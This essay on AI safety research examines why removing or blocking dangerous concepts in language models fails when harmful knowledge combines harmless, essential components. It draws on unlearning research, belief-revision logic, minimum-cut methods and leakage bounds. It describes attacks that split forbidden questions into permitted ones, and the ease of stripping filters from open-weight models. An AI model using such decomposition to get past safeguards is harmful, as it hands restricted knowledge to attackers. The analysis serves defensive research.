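# Why Blocking Concepts Fails When Harmful Knowledge Is Built from Harmless, Indispensable Parts

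## The claim and the restrictions it concerns

Dual-use knowledge serves both legitimate and harmful ends. The virology behind a vaccine can also help someone make a biological weapon, and a defender repairing a network needs much the same understanding of software flaws as an attacker. Companies that build large language models, which are AI systems that learn from vast collections of text to answer questions and carry out tasks, want to help vaccine makers and defenders without helping weapon makers and attackers. They can try to remove a dangerous subject from the model or stop the model from discussing it, but dangerous knowledge often consists of parts that are individually harmless and essential to legitimate work.

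Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem in *UnUnlearning* with a toy example that uses six features: ears, eyes, a tail, bigness, stripes and galloping. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is also big and striped is a tiger. Something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer forbids the concept of a tiger and removes it perfectly, as if the model had never learned it. The model still has all five features of a tiger, because it needs them for the permitted animals. If the developer also removes ears, eyes or tails, the model loses cats, and if the developer removes bigness or stripes, it loses zebras. Deleting the concept "cat" instead achieves little, since anyone can define it again from its three features.

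The toy example is set up so that blocking fails. If tigers needed a seventh feature that no other animal had, the developer could delete that feature and keep everything else. The example also assumes that putting a tiger together takes no skill. Whether biology, chemistry or computer security resemble the example in these respects is an empirical question.

### Three premises

Restricted knowledge is knowledge that a developer or an authority wants to keep from serving serious harm. A component is any fact, concept or skill from which, together with others, someone can assemble it. The general claim rests on three premises:

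1. Restricted knowledge divides into components, and whoever has them all can assemble it.
2. Each component is indispensable: permitted uses need it and cannot easily replace it.
3. Recombination, the putting together of the components, happens inside the model or in some other place that the restriction does not reach.

A concept-level restriction is a rule that removes or blocks a subject regardless of who asks or what they combine it with. If the premises hold, a rule that covers only the restricted concept leaves the components available for someone to assemble, while a rule that also covers the components prevents assembly but causes utility loss. Utility loss means the permitted uses that the restriction prevents or makes worse.

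This conclusion is narrower than it may sound, because it doesn't rule out that a developer may reasonably accept losing some harmless knowledge to remove harmful knowledge. The size of that loss depends on which components must be removed to block every known route to the harmful knowledge, and it could turn out to be small. A restriction that leaves the components in place fails in the sense that the harmful knowledge remains within reach, but it may still force an attacker to spend more time and effort.

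*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes the same dilemma with a copyrighted character. A developer who wants an image model never to draw Spider-Man can delete every copyrighted picture of him and retrain the model, but photographs of people in Halloween costumes may remain, and the model may still generalise to something very similar. The developer could also delete everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. That might well work, but the model would then be of little use for drawing anything.

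### What would defeat them

The best support for the first premise comes from *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, in which Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge from capability. They describe knowledge as typically local, such as a specific fact or pattern. A capability arises when many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different fields, work together, so it is spread widely through a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They write that harmful capabilities can emerge "even from combinations of seemingly harmless knowledge". They conclude that deleting knowledge from a trained model shows promise when the target is particular data, but much less when the target is a capability.

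Some restricted knowledge seems hardly to divide into parts. Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most viable use for deletion because the target is a specific, identifiable record. But even a private fact can sometimes be pieced together from other information. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model that never saw a person's medical file might still infer an illness from the person's address and age, combined with what it learnt about similar people.

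The premise is also false wherever assembly takes a rare skill. Someone can own every part of a watch and be unable to build one. The skill could be counted as another component, but most people lack it and a few permitted answers are unlikely to supply it. It is unclear how much protection this gives once a model does the assembling. Human experts find answers to questions in their field on the web more effectively than non-experts do. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, find it intuitive that the same is true of models, so a model ignorant of a field might make poor use of material it looks up. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly in large models.

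Most of the practical argument depends on the premise that the components of harmful knowledge are indispensable. The premise fails if every route to the restricted knowledge passes through a single component with little legitimate use, because the developer can remove that component and lose almost nothing. There is some reason to hope that such components exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes some kinds of training data as disproportionately responsible for dangerous capabilities. But its example is virology papers, which many people read for good reasons. Developers can remove such data with little loss only if it contributes little to anything else.

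In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) measured how close hazardous and ordinary questions can lie in a model's internal states. They compared ordinary virology exam questions with biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons that researchers use as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For each question, they recorded the model's internal state just before it answered, then projected these states onto a plane. Of the ordinary questions, 43% fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. Reducing 5,120 dimensions to two can make states look closer than they are, and questions that lie near each other do not necessarily share components. Still, a rule that blocked everything in the hazardous region would also block many ordinary virology questions.

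Barez and colleagues add that removing a model's knowledge of security vulnerabilities may cause it to miss them in the code it writes, so a restriction can make the model's own work less safe.

The evidence that recombination can happen inside the model is suggestive but incomplete. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred general knowledge from scattered pieces of their training data, but they list as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practical settings from benign data that a filter has approved. Recombination outside the model needs less proof. A user who copies several answers into a notebook and thinks about them is beyond the developer's control, and Bogen and colleagues note that controlling this would require anticipating what people do with outputs in an unbounded number of contexts.

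A restriction that takes context into account could avoid this problem. A developer who knows who is asking, or what the same person asked yesterday, can leave the components available and restrict the combination. Such a rule does not refute the claim about concept-level restrictions, since it is not one of them, but it may still be the most useful solution.

### Four restrictions in use

Lee and colleagues sort the usual methods by whether they change the training data, the weights or the model's outputs. The separate programs that developers place around a model are a fourth kind of restriction to consider.

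Data filtering, the earliest restriction, removes chosen material from the text before training begins, so that the model never learns from it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared filters for weapons-relevant content among its priorities for biological and chemical security. A filter can remove documents, but not a pattern that the model learns across thousands of harmless ones. This is one reason Bogen and colleagues doubt that removing data can guarantee much about what a model will later produce. Filtering is a concept-level restriction when the developer uses it to exclude a subject rather than one person's records, because the model has no users yet, so the restriction cannot depend on who they are. Casper and colleagues regard it as unsettled whether filtering can limit capabilities that are closely intertwined with beneficial ones,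 as offensive hacking is with defensive security.

Unlearning changes a model that already has the knowledge so that the model no longer has it or no longer shows it. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted texts less probable. Developers commonly add a second objective meant to preserve the model's behaviour on everything else. Another method, representation misdirection, trains the model so that hazardous text pushes its internal state towards random noise. Most unlearning of language models is what Bogen and colleagues call suppression, which makes an output less likely but does not guarantee that the output won't appear. They distinguish it from removal, which means that the data never influenced the weights.

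According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), the side effects arise because hazardous and benign tasks share vocabulary and reasoning pathways. A change aimed at one spreads through shared weights and degrades the other.

Unlearning a subject is usually concept-level, as filtering is, because every user gets the same weights. Some researchers are trying to make unlearning depend on context instead. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for this approach, treats a dual-use concept as one that is harmful only in particular contexts. Its labelling instructions assign the concept "computer networks" to a question about getting past firewalls, and blocking that whole concept would remove much more than the answer to that question.

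Training a model to refuse changes its behaviour but leaves the knowledge in place. The developer collects hazardous questions, pairs each with a polite refusal, and trains the model on the pairs. The model could learn to refuse only dangerous questions, but it may learn a cruder rule. When Lee and colleagues trained a model of 14 billion parameters in this simple way, its accuracy on the hazardous biology questions fell from 79.2% to 1.9%, but its average on general exam questions in biology, virology and non-scientific subjects also fell, from 79.7% to 47.9%. It refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, so the training was in effect a concept-level restriction, whatever the developer intended.

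The same experiment produced the best counterexample so far. Lee and colleagues also trained the model to give the hazardous answers only after a special marker, which the company running the model never supplies to the public, and to refuse the same questions without it. This version scored 17.9% on the hazardous questions and kept 74.2% on the general ones, and it refused 33 of the virology questions instead of 97. Across 24 further training runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively. The choice between blocking too little and blocking too much is therefore not quite as stark as in the toy example, at least for refusal. But the model still refused 30.1% of the virology questions when it had to write out its answers instead of choosing from a list. The method also depends on the company keeping the weights to itself, and because it applies to each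 question separately, it does nothing to stop somebody from combining harmless answers later.

Classifiers are separate models that screen requests before they reach the main model, or answers before they reach the user, and block some of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates such filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and the risk of misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. A classifier is concept-level if it blocks every mention of a subject, but not if its decision depends on the purpose of the request or the surrounding conversation. A model that has learnt to refuse selectively is not concept-level either. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter has to recognise Spider-Man to block him, so the system as a whole still contains the knowledge even if the main model does not.

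Classifiers also work only while the developer runs the system. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and Casper and colleagues describe disabling external filters on these open-weight models as trivial. The restrictions that remain after release are largely those built into the weights. These are the same for the vaccine maker and the attacker, and the developer cannot tell which of them is using the model. The three premises apply most strongly to restrictions like these, which cannot depend on who is asking.

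### Forbidden answers and permitted ones

This problem differs from jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into an answer that its rules forbid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists splitting a harmful task into innocuous subtasks among its examples of jailbreaks, which is reasonable for a catalogue of misuse, but the two problems need different remedies. A developer can respond to a jailbreak by training the model to follow the rule more reliably. That would not help here, because the model already follows the rule every time and gives only answers that the developer is happy for it to give.

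*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of adversary. A security adversary asks questions that each have a set of impermissible answers. It scores one if the model gives an answer from the set and zero otherwise, and the model is secure if the score is always zero. An inferential adversary starts with some degree of belief about the answer to a forbidden question and asks the model permitted questions. It succeeds to the extent that the replies strengthen its belief in the correct answer, whether or not any reply is in the impermissible set, and this gain can build up over several replies.

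A model can therefore be perfectly secure in the first sense and still reveal a great deal in the second. Safety tests usually count forbidden answers, so a model that never mentioned tigers but answered every question about cats, stripes and size would get a perfect score.

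## Logical theory of which components must be removed

Suppose a model has learned two facts, A and B, which together imply a restricted conclusion, R. If a developer deletes only R, a model that can reason can deduce it again from A and B. The developer can prevent this by also deleting A or B, by removing the model's ability to reason, or by blocking only its ability to combine A and B.

### Three ways to stop the inference

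Deleting A or B works, but it also removes whatever else depended on the deleted fact. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", treats such losses as part of what the term means. It holds that unlearning some data should leave a model approximately equivalent to one that never trained on them, so the unlearned model must lose any useful ability that model would lack. A method that deliberately keeps the ability may still be useful, but by this definition it is suppression or editing.

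Unlearning can damage a model's reasoning by accident, though nobody would remove it on purpose. *REDaCT* (2026) examines unlearning in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. On at least 95% of the prompts about the material to be forgotten, one earlier method made this reasoning collapse into loops that never reached an answer. With another earlier method, the model still leaked the facts in both its reasoning and its answers. These experiments concerned facts about authors, so they show that unlearning can damage reasoning, but not that blocking an inference requires such damage. Even a model that cannot reason may still give A and B to a user who can. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) describes such a user, an adversary who extracts both facts and deduces the third.

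An exception for A and B seems the best choice if a model can learn it, because the model would keep all its other inferences. But neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and "combine any facts except these two" is more complicated than always combining facts or never doing so. The exception may therefore cover only the phrasings that appeared in training, or it may spread to related inferences that the developer wanted to keep. This is a conjecture about how networks learn, and the selective refusal that Lee and colleagues achieved suggests that models can learn fairly fine distinctions. However, a model that declines to state R may still infer it.

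The exception must also cover every statement from which R obviously follows, because a model that cannot conclude R but can conclude "R, and today is Tuesday" is no safer. If the reasoning from A and B to R takes several steps, the exception must block at least one step on every path. Even then, a user could combine A and B on paper, and only removing A or B from the model would help against that.

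### Giving up a belief that follows from others

Logicians studied this problem decades before language models existed. In *On the logic of theory change*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) asked how to contract a theory, meaning how to remove a proposition from it. Two of them had previously worked on changes in legal codes, where repealing one provision achieves little if others still imply it.

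Their model represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that already contains everything that follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out six conditions on contraction, three of which settle most of the argument about A and B. Contraction may remove sentences but not add any. The result must not contain the unwanted sentence, unless that sentence is a truth of logic. The result must also contain everything that follows from it. Since R follows from A and B together, this last condition rules out keeping both while leaving out R, so at least one of them must be removed.

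The exemption for truths of logic limits every restriction of this kind, because if R follows from logic alone, deleting facts cannot prevent someone from deriving it. This limit probably matters little for knowledge of weapons, which depends heavily on facts about the physical world, but it could matter for a purely mathematical method.

Suppose a list contains the sentences A, B, and "if A and B, then R". Removing any one of them is enough to stop the list from implying R. The developer could therefore keep both facts, A and B, and delete the rule that connects them, provided the rule is a piece of knowledge and not a truth of logic.

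Deleting the rule usually removes too much useful knowledge. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, or how useful they are in inquiry or deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched first. Laws of nature generally rank above single facts because they explain more. A rule that turns A and B into R is likely to turn many other pairs of facts into conclusions that permitted users need.

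Logic does not determine this ranking, and a developer who cannot settle on one removes more than necessary. In the standard version of the theory, someone who cannot choose among the best ways to contract keeps only what all of them preserve. A developer who cannot decide between dropping A and dropping B would therefore drop both.

Philosophers have argued most about a condition called recovery, under which anyone who removes a sentence from their beliefs and later adds it back regains every belief lost with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had a child. Later, the reader hears from a reliable source that she had a child. Under recovery, the reader would again believe that she had a son and a daughter, although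 no reliable source has confirmed either.

Developers also have a practical reason to dislike recovery. If a model has forgotten that a method exists and how it works, a user should not be able to restore the instructions just by mentioning that the method exists. Recovery can fail when contraction works on a belief base, a list of basic beliefs that need not include their consequences. Beliefs that merely follow from the list are lost once the list no longer implies them.

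Belief bases also show why deleting a sentence and its obvious restatements may not be enough. Consider four sentences, which put into words an example that the encyclopedia gives in symbols:

- Ann is at home.
- Ann and Ben are both at home.
- At least one of them is at home.
- Ann is at home exactly when Ben is.

Someone who wants to hide where Ann is will delete the first two statements. Neither of the other two reveals where she is on its own, but together they imply that she is at home, so one of them must be deleted too.

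The general procedure, kernel contraction, finds every minimal set of sentences that implies the unwanted one, then removes at least one sentence from each set. In the terms used here, each minimal set is a derivation, and the removed sentences form a cut, which is a set of components whose removal breaks every known derivation of the restricted conclusion.

### Deep unlearning

Wu and colleagues apply much the same idea to language models. They write each fact as two objects and a relation, such as "Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross", and add rules for deducing facts from one another. The deductive closure of a set of facts is those facts plus everything the rules can deduce from them. A method deeply unlearns a fact if the fact is not in the deductive closure of what the model retains. Unlearning is superficial if the model no longer retains the fact but the rules can still deduce it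 from what remains.

In the paper's example, the target fact is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. Removing it from a model may still leave the facts that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, and the target follows from these two facts by one of the rules.

A minimal deep unlearning set is a set of facts whose removal means the target no longer follows from the facts that remain, but if the developer kept any member of the set, the target would follow again. A target may have several such sets, and a minimal set is not necessarily the smallest or the one whose removal loses the least useful knowledge. For example, one minimal set may contain a single fact that everybody uses, while another contains three that hardly anyone uses.

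To find these sets, Wu and colleagues list every combination of facts that implies the target and pick one fact at random from each combination that doesn't already contain a picked fact. They then treat each picked fact as a new target, because it may follow from other facts too. If unlearning removes the name of Wyatt's father but leaves the name of his sister's father, the missing name can probably still be deduced. Finally, they put back any fact that didn't need to be removed.

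They ran this procedure on an invented network of 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. For more than half of the facts, the procedure could find between 6 and 17 different minimal sets. Deeply unlearning a single fact could require deleting more than ten facts. The unlearning methods they tried either left too many of those facts in place or deleted too many unrelated ones.

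We probably can't infer much about biology or chemistry from these counts. Family relationships are unusually dense, and the rules that connect them have almost no exceptions. Scientific facts may be less closely connected, which would make them easier to separate. They may also support one another in ways that no list of 48 rules could capture.

Deductive closure is also a very strict standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an unrealistic idealisation because it treats the believer as a perfect reasoner. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore interpreted a closed set as what someone is committed to believing, which is more than they actually believe. Closure includes conclusions that no real attacker would have the patience or talent to reach, so a developer who meets the standard may delete much more than is needed to stop real attackers.

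### What a cut costs

Suppose a model performs 100 permitted tasks, each of which needs exactly one of five components. Component A is needed for 40 tasks, B for 25, C for 6, D for 20 and E for 9. The restricted conclusion R follows from A, B and C together, written {A, B, C}, and also from {A, D, E}.

Removing A alone breaks both derivations but loses 40 tasks. Removing C and E also breaks both and loses only 15, the fewest possible. If {B, D} also yields R, removing C and E no longer suffices, because B and D both remain. The smallest possible loss is then 26 tasks, from removing C and D.

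| Components removed | Tasks lost | Breaks {A, B, C} and {A, D, E} | Also breaks {B, D} |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and E | 15 | Yes | No |
| C and D | 26 | Yes | Yes |
| B and E | 34 | Yes | Yes |
| A | 40 | Yes | No |
| B and D | 45 | Yes | Yes |
| All five | 100 | Yes | Yes |

A developer who removes every component because each one helps to produce R loses 100 tasks, when losing 26 would be enough to block R. The developer needs to remove only one component from each derivation, and can choose the components whose removal loses the fewest tasks.

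There is a limit to how cheap a cut can be. Take any cut and any one derivation. The cut must contain at least one component of that derivation, since otherwise the derivation would survive. Removing the whole cut loses at least the tasks that this one component serves, and the component costs at least as much as the cheapest one in the derivation. Every cut therefore costs at least as much as the cheapest component of any single derivation:

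*cost of a cut ≥ cost of the cheapest component in any one derivation*

Blocking a derivation loses at least as many tasks as removing its least-needed component. The largest of these minimum losses gives the strongest lower bound on the total loss. In the example, the minimum losses for the three derivations are 6, 9 and 20 tasks, so blocking all three loses at least 20. The actual minimum is 26, because no single component blocks all three. When tasks need several components, the losses overlap and can't simply be added, but the bound still holds because removing more components never restores a task.

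A developer can also cap the number of tasks lost by removing, from each derivation, the component that the fewest tasks need. In the example, this removes C, E and D and loses 35 tasks. The best cut keeps E because removing D breaks two derivations at once.

The bound implies that the claim about harmless, indispensable parts holds in full exactly when some derivation consists entirely of indispensable components, since every cut must then remove one of them. Otherwise, every derivation has at least one dispensable component, and the developer can remove those and keep all the indispensable ones. In the toy example of Shumailov and colleagues, every feature of the tiger is indispensable, so any cut removes an indispensable feature.

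Blocking R disables few tasks if all its derivations share a rare, specialised component, because removing that component is enough. If each derivation relies on a different rare component, blocking R can disable many tasks, even though no single component is widely needed. For example, if R had fifty separate derivations, each with its own component needed by a different task, blocking R would disable fifty tasks.

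Counting tasks also treats them all as equally important. The six tasks that need C might include designing a vaccine, while the 40 that need A might be homework questions. A developer can weight the tasks differently without changing the argument, but someone has to choose the weights.

### Finding the cheapest cut

A person can check the possibilities for five components by hand, but with thousands the task becomes the minimum hitting set problem, which is to find the smallest selection that includes at least one member of every set in a collection. This problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case in a reasonable time as the collection grows, and most experts doubt that one exists. It remains NP-hard even if every derivation has only two components. Wu and colleagues met a related difficulty when they tried to find the minimal set that best matched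 what an unlearning method had removed, and they settled for a sample of such sets.

In practice, computational hardness may not be the main obstacle. Fast methods are guaranteed to find a cut whose total loss is at most k times the smallest possible, where k is the number of components in the longest derivation. Many cases are also much easier to solve than the worst case.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, avoid the hard problem by treating derivations as routes through a network. In their Harry Potter example, removing the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings from a model may leave the facts that Arthur is the father of each, from which the removed fact can be derived. If every person is a point and every fact is a line between two points, this derivation is a route from Ron through Arthur to Ginny. Finding the lines with the lowest total weight whose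 removal breaks every route between two points is the minimum-cut problem, which computers solve quickly even on large networks.

To find the routes, their method starts from one end of the target fact, prompts the model for related facts, and follows each person or thing in its answers. It also follows names that a decoding technique extracts from the model's intermediate layers, even if the answers omit them. A second language model checks whether each route supports the target, since two people can be connected without the connection proving anything. The method then discards routes containing facts to which the original model assigns low confidence, computes the cut, and passes the chosen facts and the target to an ordinary unlearning algorithm.

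For 100 targets in one model, this gave 236 facts to forget, whereas forgetting everything on the routes would have meant 616.

Treating derivations as routes can lead to unnecessary removals. The method merges the facts from all the accepted routes into one network and then breaks every route through it, including any that the merging has created. This happens in the 100-task example. If each component is one line, the only network containing {A, B, C}, {A, D, E} and {B, D} as routes also contains {C, E} as a route, although C and E do not imply R. The extra route does no harm in the example because the cut that loses the least value already includes C. If C and E had been very valuable, the method would have had to remove one of them unnecessarily.

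A larger problem is how the method estimates what is lost by removing a fact. It weights each fact by the model's confidence in it, which Wang and colleagues describe as "a proxy for removal cost", so the cut tends to spare the facts with the highest confidence. But confidence measures how surely the model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question about the fact, not how many users need the fact or what they need it for.

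This difference can change which components are removed. Suppose the model is 90% confident in each of the five components, and R follows only from {A, B, C} and {A, D, E}. Removing A gives up 0.9 of total confidence, while removing C and E gives up 1.8. The method would therefore remove A, which loses 40 tasks, instead of C and E, which would lose 15.

Something like this may be common, because the method has already discarded the model's low-confidence facts. If the remaining weights are close together, the cut with the lowest total weight is roughly the one with the fewest facts, and a few facts that appear in many derivations are likely to have many other uses too. Wu and colleagues' accuracy measure has a similar weakness, since it counts every retained fact equally.

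A developer could correct this by replacing confidence with an estimate of how many permitted requests depend on each fact. The cutting algorithm would work as before. The estimate would be hard to make, particularly for facts that matter only in combination, but it would at least reflect what users lose because of the restriction.

### Derivations that nobody has listed

Everything so far assumes that the developer knows all the derivations. A cut breaks the known ones but may leave others intact. A developer who knows only {A, B, C} and {A, D, E} will remove C and E, lose 15 tasks, and leave R available to anyone who thinks of combining B and D. If the developer later discovers this third derivation and also removes D, the total loss is 35 tasks, unless E can be restored. A developer who knew all three derivations from the start would have lost only 26.

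If the list of derivations is incomplete, the estimated loss from a restriction will be too low or, at best, right by luck. Any cut that breaks every derivation on a list also breaks every derivation on a shorter version of that list. Adding a derivation can therefore raise the minimum loss needed to break them all or leave it unchanged, but can never lower it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how many routes the search finds. On one of their two models, the search found 1,376 valid routes, while a search of a reference network built from the novels found 2,794. The setting was favourable, because seven finished books contain a limited number of characters and relationships. Biology has no comparable reference for checking a search, and new research keeps adding facts that might allow another derivation.

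Which components the developer must remove also depends on what users already know. Suppose that the developer removes C and E but the user has both from a textbook. The user now needs only A and B, or A and D, from the model. With the original two derivations, the developer can stop this user with the fewest lost tasks by removing A, which loses 40 tasks instead of 15. Removing a specialised component keeps losses low only if the component is hard to obtain elsewhere, and a component that few permitted tasks use can still be easy to look up.

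Showing that a cut fails is also much easier than showing that it succeeds, because one overlooked derivation proves failure. Proving success requires a complete list of facts and rules, which Wu and colleagues had only because they had invented the family. Even a complete list would cover only derivations that establish R outright. Someone who cannot prove R may still learn enough from the remaining components to narrow it down to two or three possibilities and try each one.

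## Information theory of what permitted answers reveal together

Information theory represents a person's beliefs as probabilities and measures how much each new answer changes them. It can therefore measure how close someone has come to a restricted conclusion, whereas logic can only determine whether the conclusion follows from a set of facts.

### Permitted pieces and the structure that joins them

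The meaning of a complex expression depends on what its parts mean and how they fit together. Philosophers of language call this the principle of compositionality, and Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, apply it to forbidden text. They write a forbidden whole as

*w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)*

where each *e* is a piece that the developer permits and *S* is the structure that joins the pieces. At least one such breakdown always exists, because every text consists of letters and a model that could not produce letters would be useless.

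A filter that checks one answer at a time can only establish whether that answer is permissible. If the pieces come from separate conversations, each passes, and the filter has no access to the others or to *S*. Screening the questions as well probably wouldn't help, since a question with a harmless answer usually looks harmless too. The paper notes a similar case in Isaac Asimov's fiction, in which several robots forbidden to harm people each carry out an apparently innocent step, and together the steps poison someone.

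The argument's main weakness, which Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, is that the user needs *S* as well as the pieces. Anyone who can arrange letters into a restricted text already knows the text, so they learn nothing from a model that supplies the letters. The argument matters in practice only if the pieces are small enough for the developer to permit but large enough to include something the user lacks, and if the user knows or can find out how to join them. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the model may sometimes supply the structure, but they give no general reason to expect this and recommend assessing the practical risk case by case.

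The 2024 version of *LLM Censorship* adds that the pieces can come from different accounts or different companies' models, in which case no single developer has them all. It also acknowledges that it focuses on worst cases and does not consider "global" methods, which examine several inputs and outputs together. Monitoring a series of requests is one practical method of this kind.

At the other extreme, a developer could restrict the model to a list of approved answers and check every combination of them. A list of 1,000 answers has about 166 million possible sets of three and more than 8 trillion sets of five. Even if someone could check them all, the model could do little more than look up answers from the list.

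### How much an answer leaks

The compositionality argument treats the forbidden whole as something a user either has or lacks. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov and colleagues instead measure how close the user gets. They express the inferential adversary's belief in the correct answer to a forbidden question as a probability between 0 and 1. The leakage from a set of replies is

*leakage = final belief × ln(final belief ÷ initial belief)*

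where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a user's belief in the correct answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9, a factor of 9. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.20, and multiplying it by the final belief of 0.9 gives a leakage of about 1.98. If the belief instead rises from 0.001 to 0.009, also a factor of 9, multiplying by 0.009 gives a leakage of only about 0.02. If we used the logarithm alone, we would rate these two changes as equally dangerous, although a user at 0.9 is nearly sure of the answer and a user at 0.009 still has almost no idea.

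Leakage counts only forbidden conclusions, unlike mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Replies that make a user certain of a harmless wrong answer add to mutual information but not to leakage. When a question has several forbidden answers, such as many texts that contain the same instructions, the leakage formula adds up the contributions from all of them.

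A higher score does not always mean greater danger. A rise in belief from one in a million to 0.1 scores 1.15, more than twice the 0.53 for a rise from 0.5 to 0.9. A belief of 0.1 may be enough for someone who can easily test ten candidates, while someone with a single attempt would much prefer 0.9. The formula also does not account for how much harm each conclusion could do, so a developer would need stricter limits for some forbidden questions than for others.

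In an experiment with WMDP questions, Glukhov and colleagues found that permitted answers leaked more information on average than a common jailbreaking method did. They also acknowledge that some purely factual questions probably can't be usefully broken down. If the answer is a single measured value that nobody could work out from other facts, questions about related subjects may reveal very little. The premise that restricted knowledge divides into components looks doubtful in such cases.

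### Leakage over several answers

A developer who wants a guarantee has to limit leakage without knowing who will ask what. Glukhov and colleagues call such a guarantee information censorship. It keeps the expected leakage, averaged over the answers the model might give, below a limit ε. The limit must hold for the worst possible set of *k* questions and for every set of starting beliefs the developer has decided to guard against.

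Since nobody can check every set of *k* questions, they prove a theorem that starts from single answers. If the expected leakage of each answer on its own is at most ε, then

*expected leakage over k answers ≤ k × ε + dependence term*

The dependence term measures how much the answers reveal about one another to someone who already knows the restricted answer. It is zero if the answers are independent once the restricted answer is fixed, or if the restricted answer determines each of them. When the term is zero, ten answers that each leak at most 0.05 leak at most 0.5 together.

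But the dependence term can also account for all of the leakage. Suppose the restricted conclusion is a digit from 0 to 9 and the model gives two permitted answers. One is a random digit, and the other is the last digit of the sum of the random and restricted digits. If the random digit is 7 and the restricted digit is 5, the answers are 7 and 2. Either answer alone leaves all ten possibilities equally likely, so it leaks nothing. Together they raise the user's belief in the correct digit from 0.1 to 1, which leaks ln 10, or about 2.30, even though ε is zero and so *k* × ε is too.

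These two answers are like harmless components, and subtraction is the structure that joins them. Assuming zero dependence is more reasonable when each answer is a separate, slightly unreliable hint at the same conclusion. When a conclusion follows only from several facts combined, the dependence may be large, and the paper offers no method for estimating it in a real model. A low limit on what each answer reveals is therefore least reassuring when harmless parts combine into something harmful.

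The theorem also assumes that the *k* questions are fixed in advance. But users can read each answer before choosing the next question, which may let them learn more from the same number of answers.

### The parallel with data privacy

Privacy researchers faced a similar problem before language models existed. Organisations that published personal data tried to protect people by deleting names and other identifiers. Glukhov and colleagues recount that this failed because some combinations of the remaining attributes were unique, and outsiders could match them with information from elsewhere. Two data releases that were each harmless alone could identify someone when combined.

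Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proposed in 2006, deals with this by limiting how much any one person's data can affect what an organisation releases. The organisation usually adds random noise to the data or to its answers about them. Information censorship adapts this approach by limiting what each release adds to an attacker's knowledge and keeping a running total over many releases. One of its defences, randomised response, comes from a method for asking sensitive questions in surveys.

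In a simple version of the survey method, a researcher asks 1,000 students whether they have ever cheated in an exam. Each student privately tosses a coin, answers honestly if it lands heads, and says yes if it lands tails. If 200 of them have cheated, about 600 will say yes. The researcher subtracts the 500 expected from the tails and doubles the remaining 100 to get 200. But nobody can infer from a single "yes" that the student has cheated.

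The method works because the noise hides facts about individual students but largely cancels out in the total the researcher wants. Honest users of a language model often want individual facts, just as attackers do, so noise makes the answers worse for both.

Differential privacy is not designed to hide general facts. A medical study showing that smoking causes cancer reveals something about every smoker, but it can still satisfy differential privacy because the result hardly depends on any one patient's data. Much restricted knowledge in biology and chemistry consists of general facts, so developers cannot protect it simply by applying differential privacy.

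### Withholding answers at random

The randomised-response defence passes on the model's answer with probability *t*. Otherwise it returns something assumed to carry no information, such as an empty reply. Glukhov and colleagues set *t* by dividing the permitted leakage per answer, ε, by the expected leakage of the worst possible answer. If the result is greater than 1, every answer can pass.

Suppose an answer leaks 2.0 in the worst case, about as much as a rise in belief from 0.1 to 0.9. The developer allows a total leakage of 0.5 over ten answers and assumes they are independent. Each answer may then leak 0.05, and 0.05 ÷ 2.0 is 0.025, so the mechanism can pass on only 1 answer in 40.

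The paper's first utility theorem follows almost immediately. If empty replies are worthless to honest users, the model's expected usefulness falls to the fraction of answers it passes on, which is 2.5% in this example. The mechanism uses the same *t* for every question, so someone who asks how to boil an egg gets an answer as rarely as someone who asks the most dangerous question. Asking more questions does not help if the total budget stays the same. Over 1,000 questions, *t* falls to 1 in 4,000, so the user can still expect only a quarter of an answer in total.

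An average of 0.5 also allows much larger leaks. Over ten questions, there is a 22% chance that at least one answer gets through. If that answer leaks 2.0, the leak is four times the whole budget. A developer trying to prevent a catastrophe may care more about this 22% chance than about the average.

The average loss of usefulness is much smaller if the mechanism covers only queries that seem to concern restricted knowledge. If these make up 5% of all queries, and all queries are equally useful, the average loss falls from 97.5% to about 4.9%. However, a virologist whose questions all fall within that 5% still loses 97.5%.

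The guarantee now also assumes that the other 95% of answers leak nothing, alone or together. This is hard to believe if restricted knowledge has harmless components, because questions about those components will often look ordinary and fall outside the 5%. Even without dependence, 50 uncovered answers that each leaked only 0.01 would use up the whole budget of 0.5.

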